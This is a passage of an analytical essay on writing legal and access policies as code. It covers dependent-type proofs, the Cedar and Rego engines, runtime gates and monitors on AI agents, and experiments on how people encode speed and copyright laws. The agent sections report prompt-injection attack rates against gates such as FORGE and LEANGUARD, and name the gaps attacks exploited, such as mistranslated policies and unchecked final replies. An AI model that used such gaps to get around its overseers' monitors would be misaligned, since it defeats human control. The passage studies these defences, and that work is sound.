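With dependent types, the programmer can put the whole coverage rule into a type. *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (Fuchs, 2025) introduces the idea with the statement 5 ≤ 6. In Agda, a dependently typed language similar to Lean, this statement is a type, and a value of that type is a proof of the statement. Agda's library provides two ways to build such proofs: zero is at most any number, and if m ≤ n then m + 1 ≤ n + 1. A proof of 5 ≤ 6 starts from 0 ≤ 1 and adds one to each side five times. Nobody can build a proof of 6 ≤ 5, because it would have to start from 1 ≤ 0, which neither method provides.

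For the MRI policy, the programmer defines a type Covered(r) whose values are proofs that request r meets the rule. In simplified notation:

```
type Covered(r)
    by_warning   : r.warning_sign = yes      -> Covered(r)
    by_treatment : 6 <= r.weeks_of_treatment
                   and r.improved = no       -> Covered(r)

approve : (r : Request) -> Covered(r) -> Approval(r)
```

The type has one line for each route to coverage. The last line gives the type of the function that issues approvals, which takes a request and a proof about that request. If the program has no other way to issue an approval, a programmer who leaves out the proof gets a type error.

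For patient A, 0 ≤ 2 leads in six steps to 6 ≤ 8, the record has "no" under "improved", and by_treatment combines these into a proof of Covered(A). Patient B had five weeks of treatment and none of the warning signs on the programmer's list. by_treatment would need a proof that 6 ≤ 5, and by_warning would need a proof that "no" equals "yes", so Covered(B) has no proof. Patient C never attended the physiotherapy, but C's record is identical to A's, so the same proof works for Covered(C).

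These records reach the program after the checker has finished, so the programmer writes a function that tests an incoming record and returns a proof if the test succeeds. The checker confirms in advance, for every possible record, that anything the function returns is a proof. If the programmer types 5 instead of 6 in the test, the program does not compile, because 5 ≤ w does not imply 6 ≤ w. But the checker cannot catch the same kind of mistake in the definition of Covered. If the programmer types 60 instead of 6 there, the checker will require proof of at least 60 weeks.

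### Refusals that require a proof

So far only approvals need a proof, so the type checker can miss wrongful refusals. Even a function that refuses everybody would compile. Suppose the programmer types 60 in the test and leaves the correct 6 in Covered. Anyone with at least sixty weeks of treatment also has at least six, so every approval still has its proof and the program compiles, but it refuses patient A without giving any evidence.

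Agda's library closes this gap with the type Dec(P), short for "decidable". A value of this type is either a "yes" with a proof of P or a "no" with a proof that P is false. A proof that P is false is a function that would turn any proof of P into a contradiction. For B, the function handles the two ways a proof of coverage could begin and shows that each is impossible. No such function can exist for A, because it would turn A's proof of coverage into a contradiction.

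If the testing function must return Dec(Covered(r)), typing 60 instead of 6 causes a compile-time error, because the program would have to include a proof that a patient with eight weeks of treatment is not covered. The code must agree with Covered on every record, whether the answer is yes or no. This protects patients, but it does not help B, whose leg is growing weaker. B's record has "no" under "warning_sign", so the insurer can refuse B and attach a valid proof.

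Requiring both kinds of proof also exposes missing information, such as the parentage of the abandoned babies in the British Nationality Act. If a record can mark the parents as unknown, an Agda program can prove neither that a parent qualifies nor that none does. The programmer then has to add another outcome, such as a request for more information, before the program will compile.

### Fuchs's comparison with Rego

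Fuchs proposes that organisations write their access policies as types, and compares this approach with Rego, the language of an open-source policy engine called Open Policy Agent. He rebuilds the introductory example from Rego's documentation in Agda. The example has five servers and two policies. No server may offer telnet, an insecure protocol for remote login, and no server reachable from the internet may offer unencrypted http. Proving that a server offers no banned protocol means proving that the overlap between its list of protocols and the banned list is empty. The database server offers only mysql, so Agda computes an empty overlap and accepts the proof. The server called "busybox" offers telnet, so its overlap with the banned list contains telnet and cannot be proved empty.

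If a server's definition is in the source code, Agda can check it at compile time. If the definition arrives later, a function tests it and returns either the server paired with a proof, or "nothing". With Rego, the application has to convert the server's description into a data format, send it to the engine and interpret the reply, and no compiler checks that the application acts on that reply. Fuchs's best argument is probably that a programmer using his design can't forget to check the policy, because the function that performs the action takes the proofs as inputs.

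He also uses proofs to guard against later edits. He sorts protocols into bad, weak and strong ones, and proves that every protocol is on exactly one list. If someone adds a protocol without classifying it, the program no longer compiles. The printed listing mistakenly puts http on both the weak and strong lists. Agda should reject the proof that those lists don't overlap, so the code Fuchs compiled presumably differs from the code he printed.

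His longer example, a film service, has a subtler fault. A user must have reached the film's age limit or have a parent's permission. One ten-year-old receives a film because his father has permitted it, while another without permission receives nothing. The program needs both the user and the film to build a proof that the user may watch, but the proof's type, SafeSender(user), includes only the user. A proof that a child may watch a cartoon therefore has the same type as a proof that he may watch a horror film, and the function that fetches films would accept it for either. The published program gives the right answers because it always tests the film the user has just requested, but the type checker would not warn a later programmer who reused an old proof for a different film.

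The fix is to write SafeSender(user, film). The MRI example avoids the problem because Covered(r) includes the request. If the type were Covered(patient), last year's proof could support this year's scan. Expressing a policy as a type therefore doesn't guarantee that it permits only what its author intended.

The film service also returns no proof when it refuses a request. Fuchs uses Dec inside some of his checks, but the function that handles requests returns "nothing" as soon as any check fails, so a check that always failed would still compile. His comparison with Rego consists of arguments and worked examples, and doesn't count the errors that either language prevented in real use.

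### Postulates

The users' ages and the parents' permissions come from outside the program, so Agda can't prove them. A postulate is a declaration that Agda accepts without proof, and Fuchs treats the results of calls to outside systems as postulates. For the insurer, one might look like this:

```
postulate weeks_reported : Patient -> Weeks
```

Anyone reading the program can then see that C's approval depends on this line. An auditor can list all the postulates in a program to see what still needs to be verified by other means, such as attendance logs, whereas most software provides no such list.

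The postulate above can introduce a wrong number of weeks, which affects only the patients whose number is wrong. If a programmer postulates a false statement such as 6 ≤ 5, it can affect every patient, because a contradiction yields a proof of anything, including Covered(r) for every r. An auditor should therefore worry more about postulated conditions than about postulated data sources.

Fuchs sketches a stricter way to handle outside data, in which trusted servers sign their claims. A proof that a user is old enough would then include the claimed age, the server that issued the claim, and evidence that the film service trusts that server. In C's case, the proof would name the clinic that reported eight weeks of physiotherapy. C would still get the scan, but the insurer would know whom to ask about the report.

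### The Lean-Agent Protocol

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie and Veda Rashi (2026) proposed a much more ambitious use of such proofs. Under their Lean-Agent Protocol, an AI agent at a financial firm may act only if Lean proves that the action complies with the firm's policies. They promise "cryptographic-level compliance certainty" and describe a firm using the protocol as "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

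Compliance officers first write policies in English, such as the paper's example, "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from Harmonic AI, translates the policy into Lean, and Lean compiles the result. When the agent tries to place an order, a program called the orchestrator intercepts the order, looks up figures such as the available capital, and turns the order into a mathematical statement. If Lean's kernel, the small program that checks finished proofs, verifies that the order satisfies the policy, the order goes through. Otherwise the system blocks it.

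In the paper's sample order, the agent buys 50,000 Apple shares at the market price. Suppose a share costs $200 and the firm has $120 million available. The order is worth $10 million and the limit is $12 million, so Lean has to verify that 10 million is at most 12 million, which it can do with complete certainty. But the figures come from the orchestrator, and even the price is an estimate, because a market order trades at whatever price the market offers.

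Another assumption is that the English sentence was translated correctly. The sentence could limit each order separately or all of the day's orders together, and code for either reading compiles. If the agent places the same order twice, it spends $20 million, which the first reading allows and the second forbids.

Rashie expects Lean to catch Aristotle's mistakes. When a proof from Aristotle confuses mathematical ideas, such as strictly and weakly decreasing sequences, Lean rejects it and Aristotle tries again. This works well in mathematics, where people usually settle on a theorem before trying to prove it. When translating a policy, however, Aristotle also writes the statement to be checked. If it writes 20% instead of 10%, Lean has no faulty proof to reject. The paper concedes that an attacker could trick Aristotle into mapping a forbidden action onto a permitted symbol, and that the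 kernel would then authorise the violation. An accidental mistranslation would have the same effect.

The paper reports no experiment showing how often this happens. Its roadmap leaves that to a first phase, in which a firm would compare Lean's verdicts with human reviewers' to measure translation fidelity and error rates. The paper also promises verification in about 5 microseconds, a figure it takes from Amazon's work on Cedar, but AWS explains that this is the average time the Lean model of Cedar takes to evaluate one test input. Checking all of Cedar's proofs and compiling the models takes 185 seconds. The 5-microsecond figure is therefore a poor guide to how long Lean would need to prove a new statement about each trade.

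The system labels an action "Refuted" whenever the kernel cannot verify it. But as the discussion of Dec showed, failing to prove that an order complies does not prove that it violates a rule. This hardly matters for trades, because a firm can sensibly block any order it has doubts about. But Rashie also discusses credit decisions, with a limit on the applicant's debt relative to income. An applicant could be refused credit even though nobody had proved that they failed any condition.

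The paper makes legal claims that its kernel cannot prove. The US market-access rule it cites, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage risk and thresholds that are "appropriate". Lean can compare an order with a threshold, but the firm still has to justify the threshold.

### Proving the checker once

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, also put Lean between an AI agent and its tools, but their claims are narrower and they tested their system. They prove in advance that their decision function always agrees with a separate mathematical definition of what the policy means. When the agent acts, the program evaluates the function without proving anything about that particular action.

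The team tried this on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a telecom company. They wrote the enforceable parts of the benchmark's English policies as 583 lines of Lean, which a language model drafted and people corrected. Five models together made at least 33 state-changing calls that the Lean policy forbids when they ran without the system, and none when they ran with it. The drop to zero is expected, because the same Lean policy both blocked the calls and defined which calls counted as violations.

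A separate, rougher comparison with the English policy is more informative. A language model acting as judge flagged 9.7% of conversations without the system and 6.5% with the version that tells the agent why it blocked a call. Sankar and colleagues audited the conversations still flagged with the system and found some mistakes by the judge, but also requirements that the Lean policy leaves out. They acknowledge that their proofs do not catch errors or omissions in the translation from English.

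The team also measured how long Lean takes to find proofs. In an offline experiment, Lean searched for a small change that would make a blocked call permissible, such as refunding the original payment method, and had to prove that the policy allows the new call. It succeeded for 88 of 252 calls, in a median of 2 milliseconds and a maximum of 70 milliseconds. That is fast enough for many uses, but the median is 400 times the figure in the Lean-Agent paper. Lean also checked 1,613 of the system's refusals as theorems, which shows that proving refusals is feasible for policies of this size.

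### Termination and Rice's theorem

The extra guarantees have costs, one of which is that every program must provably end. The reason lies in the use of programs as proofs:

```
proof : Covered(r)
proof = proof
```

This definition is meant to be a proof of coverage, but it uses itself as the evidence. Its types match, but running it would never produce a result. If the checker accepted it, every patient would have a proof of coverage. Agda and Lean therefore reject a recursive definition, one that refers to itself, unless they can establish that it eventually stops. This also excludes some harmless definitions. AWS describes how Lean rejected the natural way of representing Cedar's nested values, so the team wrote its own versions of sets and maps, which took 244 lines of code and 681 lines of proof. The restriction matters little to policy authors, because a coverage rule should always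 return an answer.

Rice's theorem describes a more basic limit on any automatic check of what programs do. No program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

When policies can run arbitrary programs, no checker can determine for every policy whether it approves at least one request. For any program q, someone could write the policy "run q to the end, then approve", which approves a request only if q stops. Such a checker would therefore also determine whether q stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every q. Requiring every policy to terminate does not remove the difficulty. The policy "approve request number n if q stops within n steps" answers every request in finite time, but whether it ever approves one still depends on whether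 q stops.

Language designers avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem by giving up some precision, expressiveness or automation. An ordinary type checker rejects some programs that would never have gone wrong, such as one whose faulty comparison is in a branch that never runs. Cedar leaves out loops, which keeps policies simple enough for a solver to analyse. Agda and Lean let programmers state almost any property, but a person has to supply the proof when the automatic methods fail. Those methods are enough for a rule like the MRI policy, which makes a few comparisons on a few fields. The theorem is therefore a much stronger reason to keep policy languages small than to doubt that a computer can check a typical coverage rule.

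### Proof effort and readability

Proofs about a whole language take more work. According to AWS, the soundness proof for Cedar's validator took 18 person-days and 4,686 lines, for a model of 532 lines. The proofs for the parts that evaluate policies and decide requests took 347 lines for 897 lines of model. Amazon does this work when the language changes, and everyone who writes a policy in Cedar benefits. An insurer that proves something about its own coverage policy may have to revise the proof whenever it revises the policy, and it needs staff who can do so. AWS warns that proof assistants have a steep learning curve.

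Dependent types reduce what a reviewer has to read, because the kernel checks the proofs and leaves only the definition of Covered, which is a few lines long. But a lawyer still has to read those lines correctly. They contain a "less than or equal" sign, and the lawyer could overlook a reversed one as easily as the law students in the Catala study did.

Patients and borrowers need reasons in ordinary language. Rashie accepts that showing a consumer the error from a failed Lean proof would be legally insufficient, and proposes that another language model translate it into English. The protocol does not prove that this translation is accurate. A simpler solution works for a small rule if the program has to prove its refusals. The proof must rule out each route to coverage, so the program can print a fixed sentence for each. B could then see which entry to dispute from a letter that reads: "Your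 record shows five weeks of treatment, and the policy requires six. Your record shows no warning sign."

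## Which rules can be enforced at the moment of decision?

The insurer can use type checkers and proofs to examine a policy before any case comes up, but it still has to make its software follow the policy in each case. A runtime gate is meant to do this. Gates work well for rules that forbid an action, provided the gate can test the rule's conditions and nobody can act without going through it. They do much less for deadlines, equal treatment and discrimination, because blocking a single action often can't prevent the breach.

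### How a gate decides

Suppose the insurer's claims software may approve a scan only if a gate running Cedar allows it. The insurer writes the MRI rule as a permission and adds a prohibition for patients whose cover has lapsed:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"approveScan", resource)
when { resource.warning_sign ||
       (resource.weeks >= 6 && !resource.improved) };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"approveScan", resource)
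when { resource.patient.cover_lapsed };
```

For patient A, who had eight weeks of physiotherapy without improvement, the process goes like this:

1. Before approving the scan, the claims software sends the engine a request naming who is acting (the software), the action (approving a scan) and the object (A's application).
2. The software attaches the data that the policies need, here A's treatment record and insurance record. Cedar's engine works only with what the application gives it.
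3. The engine selects the policies that could apply and evaluates each one. The permission comes out true and the prohibition false.
4. The engine allows the action, because at least one permission is true and no prohibition is.
5. The engine returns its answer, along with the identifiers of the policies that determined it and of any that produced errors. The software approves the scan and logs the answer.

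Other engines divide the work similarly. Each XACML policy begins with a "target", conditions that let the engine skip policies irrelevant to the request. Open Policy Agent, the engine for the Rego language, receives its data as a structured text file and answers over a web interface. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical Rego policy for company data. The policy requires a strong login, an up-to-date device, a permitted role and office hours, and it writes the reasons for any denial to an audit record. To repeat such a check a year later, an auditor would also need the data and policy version the engine used.

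The application has to obey the answer. Fuchs's complaint that no compiler checks this for Rego applies to any separate engine, including Cedar's.

These designs also treat refusal as the safe outcome. That is sensible for files, because an employee who can't open one can ask for access. But the gate above misses wrongful refusals, as does a program that requires proofs only for approvals. If the claims software refuses A, it submits no approval for the gate to check. To protect patients too, the insurer would have to make "refuse a scan" a separate action with its own conditions.

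### Cedar and Rego

Rego belongs to the Datalog family of rule languages, which grew out of database queries. Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, compare Rego with Cedar and acknowledge that parts of the comparison are subjective.

| | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in concepts | Permission, prohibition, refusal by default, nested groups | None of these; each author defines "allow" and "deny" |
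| Schema validation | Optional; checks each policy for every action in the schema | Optional; covers only the rules and data that the author links to a schema |
| Expressive power | No general loops; limited searching and text matching | Wider searching and text matching; custom ways of combining rules |
| Analysis | A solver can compare two sets of policies exactly | No comparable tool; equivalence of Datalog programs is undecidable in general |
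| Proofs | Decision procedure, validator and termination, in Lean | No formal semantics to prove things about |

Open Policy Agent's *Type checking your Rego policies with JSON schema in OPA* describes Rego's type system as gradual, meaning that the types of some fields may be known and others unknown. According to an older edition of Open Policy Agent's *Using schemas to enhance the Rego type checker*, data without a schema gets the type "Any", and the checker compares a rule with a schema only if the rule is annotated. A misspelt field in an unannotated rule can therefore go unnoticed.

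The Lean proofs in *How We Built Cedar* show, among other things, that the engine always combines permissions and prohibitions as it did for patient A, and that skipping irrelevant policies never changes the answer. Cutler and colleagues found several bugs while writing the proofs, and nearly two dozen more by comparing the Lean model with the production code on random inputs. Rego has no similar proofs, so its users have to rely on testing, though this doesn't show that its engine makes more mistakes.

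Cedar was also faster. In three sample applications, its median decision was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's. But all three use groups nested inside other groups, which Cedar supports directly but policy writers have to program themselves in Rego. Cutler and colleagues note that Rego scales far better if the application works out group memberships beforehand. Even in the largest version of their file-sharing example, Rego's median was only 0.676 milliseconds. The difference in speed matters to a cloud service that makes thousands of decisions a second, but not to an insurer that takes days over each one.

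### What Cedar's validator leaves out

The validator catches misspelt names, mismatched types, and policies that use an optional field without first testing whether it is present. If clinics may leave "improved" blank, for example, the policy's author has to provide for blank entries, but the validator accepts a policy that refuses all of them.

According to the soundness theorem in Cedar's Lean documentation, if the validator accepts the policies and the request and data fit the schema, each policy produces a yes, a no, or one of three errors. The policy may refer to a record that the application did not supply, a special function may fail (for example, when converting text to a decimal number), or a calculation may exceed the largest number Cedar can store. The validator can't rule out these errors because they depend on data that arrive later. De Moura's slides describe the theorem without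 the errors, as guaranteeing a yes or a no.

These exceptions matter because Cedar ignores policies that produce errors. Suppose the claims software fails to attach the insurance record of a patient whose cover has lapsed. The prohibition produces an error and is ignored, while the permission still applies, so the engine allows the scan even though both policies passed validation. The insurer can avoid this by moving the condition into the permission, so that it applies only if the patient's cover has not lapsed. A missing record then disables the permission, and the engine denies the scan. The claims software could also refuse the scan whenever the engine reports an error.

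### Gates that remember what an agent has read

Cedar's policies apply to one request and the data that come with it. For an AI agent, the same action may be harmless or harmful depending on what the agent did earlier. Emailing a summary to a clinic is usually fine, but not if the agent has just read a patient's confidential file and a letter from outside that contained hidden instructions. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a monitor that tracks this history and checks it against a Datalog policy. For an insurer's agent, such a policy might look like this:

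```
deny(X)         :- sends_outside(X), untrusted(X), confidential(X).
untrusted(X)    :- outside_letter(X).
untrusted(X)    :- depends_on(X, Y), untrusted(Y).
confidential(X) :- patient_file(X).
confidential(X) :- depends_on(X, Y), confidential(Y).
```

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the commas mean "and". FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event, along with the earlier events that may have influenced it. If the email depends on both the letter and the file, the third line makes it untrusted and the last makes it confidential, so the first line denies it. Because the rules refer to themselves, they also work if the agent first copies the file into a note and then writes the email from the note.

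Before an action takes effect, FORGE waits until its record of events is up to date. It then collects facts about the action, the user's verified identity and the events that may have led to the action, and works out everything that follows from them under the policy. If "deny" follows, it blocks the action. If only "allow" follows, the action proceeds. If neither follows, the operator's default applies.

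For any policy written in this form of Datalog, evaluation always ends and gives a unique answer, and FORGE blocks whatever the policy denies. Palumbo and colleagues rely on these properties and do not prove anything about a particular policy in advance. Policy writers can also check beforehand for contradictory or redundant rules, though these checks are not always complete for rules that refer to themselves.

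In one test, a system of five agents looked for evidence linking drugs to health outcomes. The policy let agents read official drug labels only after a supervising agent approved the access. The agents made 40 unapproved accesses in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. All the answers were correct in both conditions.

The effect on ordinary work varied. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD, average success for three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, partly because agents could correct themselves after a refusal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions, FORGE cut the attacks' success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success on tasks without an attack also fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. Success on those tasks fell to 33.2% under a stricter policy, which blocked consequential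 actions once the agent had read anything untrusted. Datalog applied both policies exactly, so the difference in results comes from which actions each policy blocked.

The guarantee has two conditions, which Palumbo and colleagues call complete mediation and faithful observation. Every action the policy covers must pass through the monitor before it takes effect, and the facts given to the policy must correctly describe the events and identities involved. They also assume the policy expresses what the user wanted. The few attacks that still had an effect on AgentDojo worked through the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check in that test.

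### LEANGUARD's rules

LEANGUARD, whose decision function Sankar and colleagues proved correct in advance, also takes the history into account. It has three kinds of rules, and allows a call if and only if:

- at least one permit holds,
- every applicable requirement holds,
- no applicable forbid holds, and
- none of these rules produced an error.

Under the last condition, a missing insurance record would lead to refusal, the opposite of what happens under Cedar. Rules can also refer to the past with three operators. ONCE means that something happened earlier, PREVIOUS means that something was true at the preceding relevant event, and SINCE means that a condition has held since some event. An insurer could use SINCE to require that a nurse has reviewed the file and that nobody has changed it since the review.

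Agents cannot supply the facts LEANGUARD uses to make decisions. A separate program, the adapter, reads them from the company's own database. An agent therefore can't get a scan approved by inventing weeks of physiotherapy, but a clinic's false entry would still be accepted. When a rule requires the customer's consent, that consent covers one exact action and can be used only once.

On τ²-bench, the agents' success rate was 72.7% without LEANGUARD and 70.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. When LEANGUARD told agents that a call was blocked but not why, success fell to 68.9%, a statistically significant drop. Agents that received the reason had fewer calls blocked (719 instead of 983) and more often met the missing requirement and retried successfully. Reasons for refusals therefore help the agents as well as the people affected.

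A second benchmark, DTap, tests agents with malicious instructions. LEANGUARD reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. LEANGUARD blocked all changes to records in this test, so legitimate tasks that required changes failed along with the attacks. The telecom tasks rarely required changes, and their success rate was almost the same with LEANGUARD (75.3%) as without it (75.1%). Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that a more practical policy would give less protection than the overall results suggest.

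Their guarantee depends on much the same conditions as FORGE's. The adapter must report the database accurately, and every consequential call must pass through the monitor. The guarantee also doesn't cover how a customer's words become a record of consent. In the τ²-bench experiments, another language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect records.

### Why a monitor can stop some violations and not others

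All these gates work by blocking actions, and computer scientists have a general theory of what blocking can achieve. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) reviews this theory and extends it to AI agents.

A run is a sequence of events. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so at a definite point, after which no later event can repair the breach. Formally, if a run x breaks the rule P, then there is some n such that no continuation of the first n events of x satisfies P. "The agent never emails a patient's file to an outsider" is a safety property, because the rule is irreversibly broken once the email is sent. "The insurer eventually answers every request" is not, because an answer may still come however long a patient has waited.

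Schneider showed in 2000 that a monitor able only to observe a run and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has access only to the events so far. Stopping a run that could still turn out lawful may interfere with lawful conduct, so the monitor has to wait until the next event would make the breach final. If a run breaks the rule without ever reaching such a point, the monitor never stops it.

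Edit automata, which Ligatti, Bauer and Walker described in 2005, are monitors that can also hold an action back and release it later. Ray gives the example of a rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can delay the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or block the payment immediately can't enforce this rule, because it would either let through a payment that nobody confirms or block one that somebody would have confirmed.

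Ray proves that such a gate enforces exactly those safety properties whose violations it can detect from the actions so far, assuming it gets correct answers about the rule's conditions. Drafters can sometimes work within this limit by changing the order of events. "Every refusal must be followed by written reasons" has the same problem as the payment rule, but "no refusal may go out without written reasons" is a ban that a gate can enforce.

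A monitor can prevent some events but can only observe others, such as the passing of time. Basin and colleagues added this distinction in 2013.

### Four legal rules

A ban on an action is the easiest rule to enforce. "Do not approve a scan if the patient's cover has lapsed" can be enforced because it is a safety property and the insurer controls its own approvals. Caps, such as a limit of two scans per patient per year, can also be enforced if the gate keeps a count. But counting can make a policy hard to analyse in advance. Ray proves that if a policy language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, no program can determine for every policy whether it ever forbids anything. A program can do this for a restricted language in which counters only go up and policies compare them only with fixed numbers. That language can still express caps and bans that start when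 someone withdraws consent.

A duty to decide within seven days is also a safety property, because the breach becomes final when the seventh day ends without a decision. But no gate can prevent this breach, because a gate can't stop the day from ending. Software can warn staff on the sixth day and record a breach on the eighth. If the law allows it, the insurer could also have the software approve any request still open at the deadline, which would satisfy the duty without anyone having considered the case. Ray's model does not cover such duties, because it assumes that blocking an action, and so doing nothing, can never cause a violation.

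When prevention fails, breaches can only be detected and responded to. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes a system for sharing medical data that supports this through audits. Anyone who uses data must provide enough policy statements to prove that the use is permitted, and an auditor can check the proof without knowing every organisation's rules. The paper proves that later statements cannot overturn a valid justification.

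A duty to treat like cases alike applies to pairs of decisions, because it requires the same decision for any two records that are alike in the relevant respects. Suppose two reviewers receive identical records, and one approves while the other refuses. If the policy leaves the choice to the reviewer, a gate that checks each decision separately will allow both. Computer scientists call requirements on sets of runs, like this one, hyperproperties.

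The insurer could give the gate a log of earlier decisions and have it block any decision that differs from an earlier one in a similar case. This turns the duty into a safety property of the insurer's whole decision history, but a mistaken first refusal would then force the insurer to refuse every similar patient.

If a fixed rule makes the decisions, the insurer can do better by checking the rule in advance. Such a rule always gives identical records the same answer, so the remaining concern is whether an irrelevant difference can change the outcome. Suppose the insurer adds a field for which of two regions the patient lives in. The MRI record had 212 possible values, so there are now 212 pairs of records that differ only in region. A program can test whether the rule gives both records in each pair the same answer, but people still have to decide which differences are irrelevant.

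A ban on disparate impact concerns a rule's effect on a whole population. Disparate impact means that an apparently neutral rule disadvantages a legally protected group. Suppose members of one ethnic group live mostly in areas with few physiotherapists, so fewer of them can complete six weeks of treatment. The insurer approves 50 of 100 applicants from this group and 80 of 100 others. Neither the gate nor the test on pairs would detect a problem, because every decision follows the policy and identical records get identical answers.

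If the gate tracked approval rates and blocked any refusal that widened the gap too far, a patient's answer would depend on who had applied before. Two patients with identical records could then get different answers, which breaks the duty to treat like cases alike. Approval rates also mean little until there are many decisions, and in many legal systems a good enough justification can make the disparity lawful. The insurer would do better to test the rule on past records before adopting it and audit the results afterwards. Both require data on ethnicity, which the MRI record doesn't contain.

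### When the gate has to guess

Many rules contain conditions that the gate can't test exactly, such as whether an email contains personal information. An insurer might use a language model to read doctors' letters and score how likely it is that treatment has failed. The gate would then block approvals with low scores. FORGE's Datalog lets authors include classifiers in their rules. A policy engine can apply such a score consistently, but the result is no more reliable than the score.

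The gate can make two kinds of mistake. A miss allows an approval that the policy forbids, and a false block stops one that the policy permits. Raising the required score reduces misses but blocks more patients who qualify. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any given information, each acceptable miss rate has a minimum false-block rate. Combining several models or adding rules can't lower this minimum if they use the same information. To lower it, the insurer would need better evidence, such as attendance logs.

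Even when the miss rate is small, the chance of missing at least one violation also grows with the number of attempts. If the gate misses each violation independently with probability β, the chance that at least one of H attempted violations gets through is 1 − (1 − β)^H. With a miss rate of 5% and 20 attempted violations, this is about 64%.

Ray also proves that an operator can choose a threshold that keeps the expected rate of unsafe runs below a set limit. The operator calibrates the gate on a sample of known violations, and the guarantee holds on average if future violations resemble those in the sample. It does not hold as stated if someone can manipulate the text the model reads. The safe threshold may also block everything.

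Ray's experiment tested 23 models on 132 short instructions, 35 of them violations. With a limit of 5%, the procedure blocked everything for every model. That probably reflects the small sample more than the quality of the models. Each threshold came from half of the violations, 17 or 18 examples, and the usual calibration formula needs at least 19 to certify a limit of 5%. With a limit of 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the instructions it should have allowed.

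Tests on fixed examples also miss how blocking an action changes what happens next. After a refusal, one agent may stop while another tries something else that is forbidden. Ray proves that two systems with equally accurate judges can look identical in tests without a gate and still need different amounts of blocking to stay safe. The operator therefore has to test the gate while it is running.

Ray tested gates that could block an agent's calls on the AgentDojo benchmark, running 949 attacked episodes in each condition. A gate using a small language model reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate using a larger model blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, which was not a statistically significant improvement. In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, the stricter gate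 prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when the gate was on.

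## Do people who encode the same law produce the same program?

A gate enforces whatever version of a rule its operator loads, so it matters whether two competent people would write the same version from the same legal text. Researchers have tested how people encode speed limits, copyright, bankruptcy and Italian criminal law. A type checker could catch some of the differences and mistakes they found, but it would miss most of the ones with the largest effect on people.

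### One drive, 52 programs

In 2013 the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and three colleagues at West Point, the US military academy, presented an experiment on speed limits, which look like the easiest kind of law to automate. Their paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, later became a chapter of the book *Robot Law*. They asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would find violations in the speed readings from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at the academy and had two weeks.

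During the 66-minute drive, the driver rarely exceeded the limit of 55 miles per hour, and never by more than 10. Beyer (2023), in *Can We Harness AI?*, reports that the group told to implement the letter of the law issued 498 tickets, while the group told to implement its intent issued one. These figures are probably averages, since each student wrote a separate program, but she does not say. Across all the programs, the count ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, according to *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog.

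Part of this gap arose because the researchers gave two groups of students different instructions. But the students also had to settle points that neither instruction covered. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading, whereas the car's computer supplied a steady stream, so the students had to decide how many offences a stream contains.

Suppose a car in a 55 zone produces eight speed readings: 54, 56, 57, 55, 56, 61, 62, 54. There are at least four ways to count the offences.

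| What the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 55 | 5 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 55 | 2 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 60 | 1 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 65 | 0 |

All four programs take a list of speeds and return a whole number, so a type checker accepts all four. But if the manufacturer fitted a sensor that reported twice as often, the method in the top row would produce about twice as many tickets for the same driving. That seems a good reason to reject it as a reading of the law, but it is a legal reason that does not appear in the code.

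The bottom two rows add a tolerance. According to Ars Technica, police officers usually let drivers exceed the limit by 5 to 10 miles per hour. On the recorded drive, a tolerance of 10 would have produced no tickets. Some allowance seems reasonable, because hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set to it. But adding one makes the code less faithful to the text of the law in order to match how officers apply it. "There's law on the books and law on the street," Hartzog told Ars Technica. Unlike an officer, who can choose between them at each stop, a programmer has to choose in advance for every driver.

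Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report on the session where the researchers presented the paper, says they warned against outsourcing the coding of laws, because someone with rule-making authority, rather than a programmer, needs to decide even details that seem minor. Harry Surden, who moderated, pointed out that tax-preparation software such as TurboTax already contains many such judgments, which the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

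Another group of students worked from a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed, and received a spoken briefing on it. The researchers concluded that programmers' biases can vary widely unless the responsible authority takes precautions such as writing a specification and testing the software rigorously. A specification moves the choices about runs and tolerances from the programmers to whoever writes it, which is an improvement if that person has the authority to make them.

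Afterwards the researchers asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a back door for herself.

### Three legally trained coders and the Copyright Act

The students had no legal training, which might have made them agree less. In late 2020 a team in Australia ran a similar test with three legally trained research assistants, who had already worked together on encoding legislation. Each translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 into Turnip, a language based on the same family of defeasible logics that can represent broken duties. A Turnip coder first declares the terms, most of which are yes-or-no statements called atoms, and then writes if-then rules that use them.

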